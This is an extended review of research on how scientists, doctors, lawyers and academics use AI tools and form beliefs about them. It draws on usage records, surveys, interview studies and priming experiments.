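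Use could still rise because AI doesn't have to beat a researcher to be useful. Its summary of forty papers may be worse than the researcher's own, but it takes a minute instead of a week. About 85 percent of Wiley's respondents said AI had made them more efficient, and nearly three quarters said it had improved both the quantity and the quality of their work. But the share concerned about inaccuracies and hallucinations also rose, from 51 to 64 percent, and the share concerned about privacy and security rose from 47 to 58 percent. People who use a product every week have more chances to notice its errors, so their concern can grow even while its error rate falls.

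### Free chatbots, paid products and agents

People probably disagree about how good AI is partly because they have used different products. In Wiley's survey, 70 percent of researchers used a free tool, although 48 percent had access to a paid one. Eighty percent of respondents used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 25 percent used AI research assistants. On average, just 11 percent had heard of the specialised research tools that Wiley asked about. A chemist who has used only a free chatbot might rightly conclude that it is poor at finding relevant papers, but wrongly assume the same of a product that searches the chemistry literature.

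The corporate researchers fit this explanation. Their employers provided AI tools for 58 percent of them, against 40 percent across all sectors, and they said AI outperformed humans on 50 percent of uses, against an average of 30 percent. Fewer of them complained about a lack of guidelines and training (44 percent, against 57 percent overall). But companies also give researchers different work and may hire people who are keener on AI, so the survey can't separate the effect of better products from the effect of these differences.

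The gap between chatbots and agents may matter more than the gap between free and paid chatbots. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. It found that 81 percent had tried chatbots in their research, mainly to write code and edit prose, but only 20 percent had adopted coding agents, which write analysis code and then run it. A political scientist who has never used an agent might say that AI can suggest a regression but can't run one, which would be true of the tools she has used but not of the agents she could buy.

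Anthropic's economists reported in *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) that the share of surveyed quantitative social scientists who regularly used coding agents rose from 20 percent in March to 40 percent in October.

In an experiment from the same work, Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, randomly gave 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code, its own agent, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those given access were more likely to use AI for cleaning data (34 percent, against 25 percent of the control group), for analysis (42 against 35) and for checking whether results hold up under different assumptions (39 against 28). But for each task, most of those with free access still did not use AI. Something other than price held them back, perhaps a lack of time, unsuitable projects, an objection on principle,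 or a belief that the agent wouldn't do the job well.

After six months, the researchers with access had started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper. Researchers who had adopted agents on their own did produce more research than those who hadn't. Since the randomised groups showed no such gap in papers, part of that difference probably reflects who chooses to adopt agents. Surveys that compare users with non-users have the same weakness, including when they compare the two groups' opinions of AI.

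### What scientists use chatbots for

*Science at the Frontier* (2026), by Liao, Shan and Chatterji, covers more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a free plan that OpenAI offers to researchers. The three, all OpenAI employees or contractors, used a program to sort the messages. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. A Chinese news report on the study, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), gives the shares as 28 percent for reading and learning and 27 percent for writing and communication.

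About 68 percent of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. OpenAI counted anyone who sent at least three such messages in the period, and the scientists sent about 320 messages each on average, so the figure can include people who rarely used ChatGPT for this purpose. Among the messages about ideas, 36 percent asked ChatGPT to improve an idea the scientist already had, 35 percent gave it a specific question to help with, and 23 percent asked it to propose research questions. Liao and colleagues found that scientists who were looking for a direction often asked what to investigate, while those working on a particular question usually supplied it themselves.

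Someone who thought of ChatGPT purely as a search engine would have little reason to ask it to improve a hypothesis, so that idea can't explain everything these scientists do with it. It is harder to tell how else they picture it. A biologist might ask for ten research questions because she believes the system reasons well about biology, or because she believes it recombines phrases from old papers and that one of the ten could give her an idea.

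Google's figures look quite different. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, drew on about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, Google's family of models, and on a survey of more than 600 scientists carried out with researchers at MIT and elsewhere. To isolate scientific work, they removed private and educational conversations, kept only the occupations in which research is concentrated, and then applied a classifier for science, because many people in those occupations do no science. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites their finding that data analysis and modelling took up 42 percent of the interactions and research communication 14 percent.

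These figures don't show that Gemini's users see AI as a statistician and ChatGPT's users see it as a reader and editor, because the companies sorted activities into different categories and the products attract different people. Two counts of OpenAI's own data also disagree. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* cites OpenAI figures for June and July 2026 in which reading and acquiring knowledge account for more than 35 percent of ChatGPT requests, and writing for more than 30 percent. That count separates ChatGPT from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whereas the 28 and 27 percent include messages to both. The 28 and 27 percent are also averages across scientists, which weight heavy and light users equally, while a count of requests gives heavy users more weight.

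### Does use follow ability?

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) comes closest to testing whether scientists use AI for tasks it does well. It covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude, the company's chatbot, and with Claude Code, and compares the share of sessions spent on each activity with an estimate of how researchers divide their time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), the sessions ran from 2 August to 30 September 2026 and all came from consumer plans. The figures below come from EconoTimes and, for writing, from a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026).

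| Research activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The study also used a language model to rate how well AI could in theory perform each task. Tasks rated in the top fifth made up a share of Claude sessions about twice as large as their share of researchers' time, and on Claude Code about four times as large. Tasks in the bottom fifth, most of them physical, hardly appeared.

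We would expect this pattern if scientists had roughly accurate mental models of Claude, but they could also produce it by returning to whatever worked last time, with no particular idea of the technology. Some of the pattern is trivial, since everyone knows a chatbot can't do physical work such as feeding mice. Comparing only tasks done entirely at a computer would be a harder test of their understanding. A language model also supplied both the ability ratings and the session labels, so if it misjudges what AI can do, the ratings would be wrong without anyone noticing.

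These results don't rule out underuse either. If a historian never asks Claude to transcribe scanned letters because she assumes it would fail, Anthropic has no session to count. The company knows how often people use Claude for a task relative to the time the task takes, but not how often they would use it if they knew exactly what it could do.

Anthropic surveyed 528 scientists, mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences, who ranked generating ideas and hypotheses as the activity most important to research results, followed by gathering data. Yet generating ideas accounted for only 4.2 percent of Claude sessions. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic suggested that scientists may work out ideas during sessions that the classifier labelled as something else, that some prefer to develop ideas themselves, and that some consider current AI limited in this area. Only the last explanation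 concerns how scientists picture AI. The share was 8 percent in a separate sample from Claude Science, a product for researchers that had entered beta testing in June, so the product or the kind of person who uses it also makes a difference.

The people who appear most often in Anthropic's records are also far from typical. 박 reports that computer scientists make up 4.3 percent of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7 percent of Claude Code sessions. Specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2 percent of researchers but accounted for 15.2 percent of sessions, almost thirteen times their share. Medicine had the third-largest share of Claude sessions, at 7.7 percent, but this was low for the number of medical researchers, many of whom spend much of their time with patients. Apart from economists, scholars in the humanities and social sciences made little use of Claude Code.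 So the researchers who see agents at work every day are largely those who already know how such systems function. Philosophers probably get their idea of AI from chatbots and the news.

### How people check the output

People's trust in AI should show in how carefully they check its output. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. 智东西 reported rates of 38 percent for writing and 34 percent for both research software and the analysis of evidence and theory. Within the same type of task, scientists followed up more often when a request required more scientific expertise.

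This might mean that the scientists are well calibrated and look harder where errors are more likely. It might also mean that ChatGPT gave worse answers to the hard requests and they noticed. Follow-up messages are also an unreliable measure of checking. A physicist who works through a derivation on paper and finds it correct sends no follow-up, and neither does a colleague who pastes it into a manuscript unread. OpenAI surveyed 251 of the scientists, and the difficulty they named most often, at 45.4 percent, was the time needed to check and correct output.

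In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, Eisty (2026) studied checking done outside the chat, using 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who write code, most of them at American universities. Each researcher described one task, how they had used AI for it and how they had judged the result. More than half the accounts mentioned running the code, but few researchers wrote automated tests or had another person review the code. Running a program shows whether it crashes and whether the answer looks plausible, but would not show that it had silently dropped every patient with a missing blood test.

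Eisty then compared the accounts with the researchers' ratings of their own confidence. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more. This makes sense, since beginners have less skill to compare with the AI's. Surprisingly, the two groups still used AI for similar tasks and checked its code in similar ways. Researchers' confidence in their evaluations was associated mainly with their confidence in the tool and in themselves, and not with how they checked the code.

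These recollections date from 2025 and cover only one task each, but they are a reason not to assume that a person's opinion of AI determines how they use it. A junior researcher who trusts AI too much and a senior one who trusts it too little might both run the script once, glance at the graph and move on.

### Time saved and discoveries expected

Researchers in all these surveys report that AI saves them time. Codreanu and colleagues' respondents said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, and that they spent most of that time on more research. OpenAI's respondents estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at the same quality. Their estimates ranged from 1.35 times for research administration to 2.83 times for writing software.

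These estimates can be reconciled if the 1.9 applies to the work people do with AI. Each hour of that work would otherwise have taken 1.9 hours, so it saves 0.9 hours. Saving seven hours a week would then take about 7.8 hours of work with AI, or roughly one working day. The two groups of scientists are different, so this shows only that the numbers are compatible.

*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s coverage, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the reported gains because, he says, people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. Codreanu and colleagues' respondents also reported problems later in the research process: a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent verifying output and a shift toward safer questions.

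OpenAI also asked scientists about the future, and 98 percent of the 250 who answered expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Half thought an important discovery that would take ten years without AI would take four to seven years with it, and about 22 percent thought it would take three years or less. That last figure was 31 percent in mathematics and statistics and 10 percent in engineering, but the 250 scientists were spread over several fields, so the percentage for each field is based on few answers.

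The researchers who told Wiley that AI beats humans on under a third of tasks might well have agreed with the 98 percent. Of the reasons OpenAI's respondents gave, as listed by 智东西, 52 percent concern doing research tasks faster, 23 percent finding more promising questions and 14 percent exploring a wider range of them. A scientist can expect faster discovery from a fast but mediocre assistant, so her answer about the future of her field is weak evidence of what she thinks the system is.

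### Why use does not reveal belief

Some researchers avoid AI for reasons that have nothing to do with its ability. *Is it Okay to Use Generative AI in Sociological Research?* (Taylor, 2026) reports a survey that asked sociologists about 19 ways of using it. Forty percent considered it unacceptable to have AI generate the outline of an article, while 34 percent considered it acceptable even without disclosure. Only 5 percent rejected every use. Quantitative researchers, men and people whose first language isn't English were more accepting. A sociologist who writes her own outlines may think a chatbot would do it badly, or she may think it would do it well but that an author should do her own thinking. A survey that asks only whether she uses AI for outlines would not distinguish between these reasons.

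Rules and reputation also affect what people admit. In Taylor's survey, 82.2 percent supported mandatory disclosure statements in journals, but only 22 percent trusted such statements. Company records avoid this problem because they show what people did. In OpenAI's records, more than a quarter of the scientists had used ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. These scientists may have reviewed for journals that allow it, or assessed papers for their own purposes, but reviewers might well have reported less of it in a survey.

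The people in the records are self-selected. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) describes more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 researchers, for the free plan. The company assigned the first 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants. A lottery makes the winners representative of the applicants, but not of scientists who never applied. Someone who thinks language models are useless parrots is unlikely to apply, so people with the most dismissive views of AI are largely missing from the sample.

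The labels on the messages contain errors too. To protect privacy, OpenAI's researchers saw only the categories that a program assigned to the messages, not the messages themselves. Anthropic tested its classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels. 박 reports that the classifier found the right field for 83 percent and the right task for 69 percent. The figure for tasks fell to 64 percent when the testers excluded transcripts that contained the label's wording. Anthropic's broad results barely changed when the researchers kept only the sessions that the classifier labeled with confidence. The share for data analysis is therefore fairly dependable, but the share for any single laboratory procedure is much less so.

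Outside researchers who use such records have the same difficulty. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three external groups design studies of about 250,000 Claude conversations (Anthropic, 2026). A language model answered the groups' questions about each conversation. A badly worded question could lead it to sort conversations into misleading categories, and these mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. The groups first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there failed on the Claude conversations because the two sets of chats involved different uses.

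One of the groups, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, found that in more than half the conversations people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This was most common when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. Earlier research had suggested that people keep such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations the person set the direction while Claude assisted, and people usually adapted its output instead of copying it. These were members of the public, not lawyers, but when clients bring a lawyer drafts from Claude, their use of AI shapes her idea of it, as her own use does.

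Another problem with surveys is that respondents decide for themselves what counts as AI. Nearly half of the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed use "some form of AI" every day, and they use specialised scientific models about as much as coding assistants. A structural biologist who runs AlphaFold daily to predict the shapes of proteins is a daily user of AI even if she has never opened a chatbot, and her high opinion of "AI" is an opinion of AlphaFold. A doctor whose records software drafts her visit notes might say she doesn't use AI because she thinks of the software as dictation. A lawyer might say the same if his case-law database has added a language model to its search box without announcing it.

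For the same reason, one can't use the figures on scientists to estimate how doctors and lawyers use AI. Anthropic counted only consumer plans, so a product that a hospital or law firm bought for its staff would not appear in the data. Confidentiality, liability and the employer's choice of software may also keep a physician from using a tool she thinks is excellent, or lead her to use one she distrusts every day.

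Surveys could reveal far more about how people picture AI by asking them to predict what their own product will do than by asking whether they used "AI" last month. A survey might ask lawyers whether the system looks up the cases it cites, whether it will remember tomorrow what they told it today, and whether it could send an email without their approval. Researchers could then compare the answers with how each firm has set up the product.

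## What interviews and fieldwork show

Since 2024, several research groups have asked doctors, lawyers and academics what they think AI is. The interviewees described their ideas about the technology, but they also talked a good deal about who gets blamed for a mistake, what clients allow and what colleagues would think. These pressures, rather than mental models, could explain how professionals use AI.

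### What doctors say they are using

Super, Bawa and Asan (2026), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, interviewed 15 primary care doctors between February and June 2025, eight in the Netherlands and seven in the United States. All of them had used a language model in their practice, and a third had an IT role or specialist IT knowledge. The researchers say doctors commonly used the models as an "assistive search engine", to look up anything from a definition to recent studies. Some doctors went beyond searching. One Dutch doctor had a 60-year-old patient who was so ill that he was about to send her to hospital, and he had no idea what was wrong. With her consent, he described the case to a language model, which suggested a rare systemic disease. He looked it up in his guidebook and, by his account, the suggestion was right. Another doctor asked a model questions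 that he would otherwise have sent to a specialist at the nearby hospital, where an answer takes days.

People also think of different AI products in different ways. For *Context Collapse* (2026), Moss, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 15 people in the United States and Canada who often use AI at work, among them a physician, a radiologist, a pharmacist and a legal manager. Participants also shared past work on screen or demonstrated how they write prompts. The physician called OpenEvidence, a product that answers medical questions from published papers, "simply a search engine". When a senior doctor on a ward round asked whether a patient with kidney disease could start a certain drug, the physician looked it up in about 30 seconds while the team discussed the next problem. The physician pasted 20 or 30 pages of hospital records into a second product to get a timeline of a patient's stay,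 and used ChatGPT, which had stored hundreds of pages of the physician's writing, to answer a departmental questionnaire in their own style.

Unlike a search engine, though, OpenEvidence also writes the answer. A physician can read that answer in thirty seconds, but probably not the papers behind it. The answer mattered little in this case, because the physician decided to wait for that day's heart scan before starting the drug.

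The primary care doctors checked answers in several ways. One preferred Perplexity, a chatbot that lists its sources, and grew suspicious when it cited a site he considered unreliable. Another relied on gut feeling to judge whether an answer was suitable or weird. Gut feeling is a reasonable check on familiar topics, but doctors often used these models for rare cases and specialties they did not know well, where they had the least experience to base it on.

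For *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students*, published in January 2026, Alazzawi interviewed 15 students aged 18 to 23 at two medical schools. All of them used ChatGPT, and 13 used it in place of Google. But nine considered it inadequate for questions about treatment guidelines, which the students preferred to get from official sources. This caution makes less sense for a product that searches the official guidelines.

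All 15 students had received outdated or invented answers from ChatGPT. Eight said they relied on it too much, meaning they turned to it before trying to work something out themselves. Because these eight already knew from experience that it makes mistakes, a lecture on hallucination would teach them little. Eight students, not necessarily the same ones, were unaware of some of the things ChatGPT could do. Nine had learned new uses from friends, so what students thought it could do depended partly on whom they knew.

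### Why lawyers check everything

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, interviewed 18 lawyers who work outside the courts, on matters such as takeovers, investments and compliance. Part of their job is to establish facts, such as whether a company's shareholders are the people it names. Thirteen had practised for two years or less. All but one had used generative AI, and they described it mainly as a starting point. They asked it for the first draft of an opinion, an overview of an unfamiliar industry, or keywords for searching public records, but they did not use it to decide whether a fact was true.

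Fifteen of the 18 participants linked this caution to liability. A lawyer is responsible for a false provision in a draft, even if a machine wrote it. One lawyer traced every regulation the system cited back to the official text. Participants said this could take longer than doing the verification by hand.

These habits reveal little about how reliable the lawyers think AI is, since even rare errors are worth checking for when they cost enough. Whether the system is worth using then depends mostly on time. Suppose the work takes h hours by hand, while it takes d hours to get a draft from the system and v hours to verify and correct it. A lawyer who has to verify everything saves time only if

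d + v < h.

The error rate affects this only through the time she spends on corrections. Most of the features the lawyers wanted in future products would reduce the time needed to check the output. One asked for a dated screenshot of the registry entry behind each claim about a shareholder, and another for footnotes that open the full text of a law. A third wanted the system to mark information from official sites as, say, 99 percent credible. The third request does depend on a mental model, because the label would help only if the system could judge its sources well.

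Super and colleagues interviewed an American family doctor who imagined explaining himself in court after harming a patient. He thought a doctor who had followed the textbook would get some sympathy, while one who said "ChatGPT told me to do it" would not. His argument depends on what other doctors accept as standard practice, so evidence that ChatGPT was more accurate than the textbook would not answer it until the profession changed its standard. Then the same fear of blame might push doctors to use AI.

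### Confidentiality and vague prompts

Fourteen of the 18 lawyers worried about putting clients' documents into an AI system. One said that if a client forbids AI, the lawyer must comply no matter how secure the system is. So a lawyer may avoid AI because a client forbids it, whatever the lawyer thinks of it.

For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) interviewed 24 professionals from eight industries. They recruited participants between July and September 2024, focusing on strictly regulated fields such as law and healthcare. A management consultant compared using a language model to throwing trade secrets into a black box. A corporate lawyer described working in a "gray area" because the company had no formal policy on AI. Participants feared that later versions of a model might absorb what they typed, so they removed names, kept their prompts vague or deliberately changed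 details. However, Hu and colleagues gave everyone a short introduction to language models before the interviews, so some of these ideas may have come from the researchers.

The fear is justified for some products but not others, and professionals do not always find out which. A Dutch doctor felt safer with Juvoly, an AI scribe that writes up consultations, than with ChatGPT, but admitted he had not really done a background check on Juvoly.

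Vague prompts can also affect what people think of AI. Another Dutch doctor said he had "learned the hard way" that giving a model more information produces much better results. A lawyer who, out of caution, leaves out the industry, the sums and the names of the parties will tend to get general advice, and she may underestimate the system because she concludes that it can't give anything more specific. Researchers could test this by showing lawyers the system's answers to either a full or a disguised version of the same case, then asking what they think it can do.

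### Accurate but shallow

Academics have other reasons for being wary of AI. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) watched 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, think aloud as they looked for literature and research ideas in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. The participants mainly used Research Rabbit, which maps papers through their citations, and Elicit, which uses a language model to summarise and compare papers.

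Seven of the 15 lost confidence in AI when its summaries or ideas were too general, even if they were accurate. A doctoral student in education technology said she already knew basically everything in one summary. She was more curious about how changing the elements it described would affect the outcome.

A summary of a field will look shallow to anyone who knows the field well, whoever wrote it. That shallowness is a good reason for an expert to find the summary useless, but a weaker reason to doubt that the system can help with original research. The prompt also matters, and one participant said he sometimes had to write a long paragraph to get anything specific. The researchers also chose the two main tools themselves and bought Elicit's cheapest subscription, so participants were partly judging products they might not have picked.

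Confident wording also caused trouble. One participant had given up on AI tools after they kept answering whatever he asked, even when the answer was barely relevant. A neuroscience student complained of citations that were surely real but unrelated to her topic. Participants often based their trust in a paper on whether they knew its authors' earlier work. This helps them judge the paper, but not whether Elicit has summarised it correctly.

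Ten of the 15 used AI only for supporting tasks such as organising papers. An associate professor who studies misinformation used it for trivial things that support her arguments, but not to form the arguments themselves. Some of this reluctance comes from how people see scholarship rather than how they see AI. One doctoral student hesitated to use AI for literature reviews because she sees a review as a way to explain how her own research builds on earlier work. She would probably still hesitate even if AI could summarise other people's papers flawlessly.

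People may also describe their work in interviews as more independent than it is. In OpenAI's usage records, about two thirds of scientists had used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, which is close to the work these participants said they kept for themselves. The two groups differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Hiding the use of AI

For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used generative AI for work at least once a week. The interviews took place in December 2024 and January 2025, and the participants included a trainee solicitor, an astrophysicist and a university lecturer. The trainee used an AI product that draws on earlier cases to answer questions, and she considered it faster and more efficient than going through books. She didn't mention it to older colleagues because she expected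 them to look down on it. Someone at her firm could easily mistake her silence for distrust of AI.

The lecturer used guidelines for catching students' AI use to help him keep words such as "delves" out of his own writing. Xia and colleagues distinguish between people who hide AI use because they fear stigma and people who rework the output because it isn't good enough. Some of those who reworked it felt that their corrections confirmed their expertise. This gives them a motive to find fault with AI's drafts. The drafts may well have needed the work, but the researchers did not have anyone rate them independently.

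When people hide their use of AI, they can distort their colleagues' view of it. Several participants said they could recognise AI-written text, and described it as average or as missing the point. But they can only judge by the text they recognise. Suppose lawyers at a firm write 100 memos with AI, of which 30 are clumsy and 70 are good. If readers notice the AI use in 80 percent of the clumsy memos but only 10 percent of the good ones, they will notice 24 clumsy memos and 7 good ones. They will conclude that more than three quarters of AI-assisted memos are clumsy, when the true share is 30 percent. Colleagues who never use AI have little other evidence, so careful users who hide their use may be leading them to underestimate it.

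Secrecy also keeps people from learning from one another. A young data analyst was surprised to find that his boss used AI, since he had assumed that someone so senior wrote his reports unaided. A cybersecurity engineer believed that everyone at her company used it but nobody said so, because the official policy was still a draft. Another man fixed a colleague's spreadsheet with AI but didn't tell her how, and she thought he was a genius.

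### Menial work under human review

Woodruff and colleagues held workshops in three American cities, where they asked 54 people from seven industries, including law and education, how generative AI would affect their work. They reported the results in 2024 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Participants mostly expected AI to do menial tasks while people reviewed its output. They did not generally expect the upheaval the press was predicting.

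By their own accounts, professionals still generally meet the expectation that a human will review AI output. Much of the work they give AI is also still routine. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), a study across several professions, nine participants mentioned using generative AI to gather, organise and summarise material, while only one mentioned using it to predict how a judge might rule.

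AI can also do skilled work, such as naming a disease that has baffled an experienced doctor or finding a contract risk that a lawyer had overlooked. Reviewing its output has turned out to be much of the labour. An analyst interviewed by Hu and colleagues said that AI did not improve efficiency and only added to the "auditing" workload. The people in the workshops pictured a machine that would do the dull part of the job and leave them the interesting part, but a lawyer who spends the afternoon tracing citations to official texts can be left with the dull part.

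Routine work also trains people. Han and colleagues point out that junior lawyers develop their judgment by going through documents and registries, where they learn what an unreliable disclosure looks like. A firm that gives this work to AI may save time now but later lack people who can review the results. Woodruff's participants also worried about the loss of skills.

### How AI professionals picture AI

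People who build and sell AI disagreed about what it is in interviews by Anthis and colleagues, which suggests that technical knowledge doesn't settle the question. Their disagreements fell into three debates, which the study calls method, mind and morality. The study included 30 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Thirteen people took part in both years, for a total of 44 people. They had worked in AI for nine years on average, mostly as managers, data scientists, researchers or engineers.

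The debate over method is about how AI gains its abilities. In the top-down view, experts build their knowledge into the system, while in the bottom-up view, abilities emerge from large amounts of data and computing power. One manager complained that people no longer cared about experiments or causal models and just wanted to "predict, predict, predict". Others considered ever larger systems inevitable. The bottom-up view also appears in medicine, where an American doctor told Super and colleagues that a model is only as good as its training data.

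Views on whether AI has a mind range from seeing it as a tool to seeing it as a coworker. In 2023 one participant dismissed talk of AI coworkers as a marketing ploy, while another was willing to call a chatbot an "early proto-entity". A researcher at a leading AI company compared such systems to a cacophony of ten million personalities, probably with no overarching goal.

This debate tends to merge two separate questions, how much the machine does by itself and how closely a person is involved. Anthis and colleagues cite a classification that keeps them apart:

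| | Low human involvement | High human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Low AI autonomy** | Tool | Servant |
| **High AI autonomy** | Assistant | Mediator |

A lawyer who says that her AI product is "just a tool" might mean that it takes no initiative, or that she stays in charge. If the product is an agent that works through hundreds of contracts by itself but needs her approval before it sends anything, she could be wrong that it takes no initiative but right that she stays in charge.

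The debate over morality is about whether to slow AI development or speed it up. Some participants wanted more regulation, while one said he already had his ethics covered. The doctors and lawyers in the other interview studies talked much more about data protection and their own professional duties. The interviewers had asked them about daily work, so they may still care about the pace of AI development.

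The two groups differ more clearly on responsibility. One AI professional described systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", built by so many people that no one is fully accountable. Others blamed the data, or the people who put the technology to harmful use. A lawyer cannot shift the blame this way, because she signs the opinion. Believing that AI is only a tool can therefore make a developer feel less responsible and a lawyer more so. This comparison is tentative, because Anthis and colleagues did not measure how frames affect people's actions.

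### What small samples cannot establish

Counts such as "seven of 15" are poor estimates of the proportion in a whole profession. None of the groups who interviewed doctors, lawyers and academics drew a random sample, and their ways of finding people left out some kinds of professional. Even if Gautam and Choi had drawn their 15 researchers at random, their count of seven would give a 95 percent confidence interval of 21 to 73 percent.

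| Study | Date | How the researchers found participants | Who is probably missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super and colleagues | Interviews February to June 2025 | Personal contacts, doctors' associations and referrals; only users of language models | Doctors who reject AI or have never tried it |
| Moss and colleagues | Published 2026 | Selection from 235 volunteers by job and frequent use | Occasional users |
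| Alazzawi | Published January 2026 | University mailing lists and posters | Students with little interest in AI |
| Han and colleagues | Published April 2026 | Social media and lawyers' own networks | Litigators and most senior lawyers |
| Hu and colleagues | Recruitment July to September 2024 | Word of mouth, with a focus on strictly regulated fields | People with few worries about compliance |
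| Gautam and Choi | Published 2026 | Mailing lists, contacts and conference posters | Most senior academics |
| Xia and colleagues | Interviews December 2024 to January 2025 | An online recruitment platform; only weekly users whose employers had not banned AI | Non-users, and people who use AI despite a ban |

Interviewees also explain their behaviour after the fact. A lawyer who never got round to learning a product might say she avoids it because of liability, since that sounds better. Fear of blame and a low opinion of AI can lead to the same refusal, and she may not know which matters more. Researchers can investigate by comparing lawyers' use of AI with their clients' instructions. If a lawyer avoids AI even on matters where the client allows it, confidentiality is not her only reason.

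The professionals Hu and colleagues met in 2024 were judging products that are now two years old. Most of the doctors, lawyers and academics in these studies talked about systems that answer questions or draft text, and said very little about agents.

### Watching people at work

In a study published in 2022, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed how radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and children's bone age. The tools analysed images and were not language models. Their results often differed from a radiologist's first judgment and came without reasons, which left the radiologist less certain. Only the lung specialists consistently took the results into account in their final judgments. They worked out how the tool's finding related to what they saw themselves. Radiologists in the other two departments did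 not, and the tools contributed little to their decisions.

All three groups were in the same profession at the same hospital, so they worked under much the same liability rules. Liability alone therefore cannot explain why only one group engaged with AI, although the departments also differed in their tools and tasks.

A specialist who consults a chatbot may have no initial judgment to compare with its answer. The radiologist in the study by Moss and colleagues used ChatGPT or similar tools for strange tumours that had never come up in training. The radiologist hesitated to trust the suggestions, but treated them as a starting point and then looked them up in a reference work. A chatbot will also give reasons when asked. A careful specialist who sees only a result goes back to the image, but a fluent explanation might make that seem unnecessary.

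There are few ethnographies of how people use language models in hospitals, law firms and university departments. An ethnographer spends weeks or months in a workplace and sees what people do when nobody is asking them about it. Most recent research relies on single interviews of about an hour or less. Gautam and Choi did watch people work, but on tasks that the researchers had set.

*Configuration Work* (2025) explains part of the difficulty of observing AI use at work. Much of this use is unsanctioned, so people conceal it or play it down. It also takes place between one person and a commercial product, so an ethnographer at the next desk might see only someone typing. Participants in the study therefore went through their work with AI again in a studio outside the workplace, where they were probably more open than they would be in front of a manager. But the studio also excludes people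 who may influence how they use AI at work, such as a client who forbids it or an older colleague who looks down on it.

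## Experiments on how beliefs about AI form and what they change

A lawyer who thinks poorly of AI may avoid it because of that opinion, or she may have formed the opinion after avoiding it. Surveys and interviews can't easily distinguish the two. An experiment can help if researchers give people the same system but randomly vary its description. Any consistent difference in behaviour must then come from the description.

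### Same system, different description

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, had 310 people talk to a mental-health chatbot. They told some participants that it cared about its users, some that it was manipulative, and the rest that it had no motives. People who perceived a caring motive found the chatbot more trustworthy, more empathetic and more effective. But this comparison groups people by the motive they perceived, which did not always match what they were told. Someone who enjoyed the conversation might have decided afterwards that the chatbot cared.

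Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, introduced 260 participants to an AI agent using metaphors that suggested either high or low competence. The "agent" was a hidden human operator who didn't know which metaphor each participant had seen. After working with it, participants who had expected low competence rated it higher than those who had expected high competence.

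Both experiments are old. The better of Pataranutaporn and colleagues' two chatbots ran on GPT-3, and Khadpe and colleagues used no language model at all. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer systems, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each of 162 American online workers saw a page that introduced a model with scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of them, a better model for another third, and a worse one for the rest. All of them then used their model to recreate an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms.

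Before anyone had typed a word, the oversold group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79. Researchers often express such a gap as

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s,

the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. Here d was 0.66. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen oversold participant would give the higher rating about 68 percent of the time. For usefulness and ease of use, d was 0.43. How often people used chatbots made no difference to the size of these effects.

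The gap in impressions narrowed after the three tasks but did not close, even though the oversold group generally had weaker models. Nobody can oversell the strongest model in a family or undersell the weakest, so 36 of the 54 oversold participants had the weakest model and 36 of the 54 undersold participants had the strongest.

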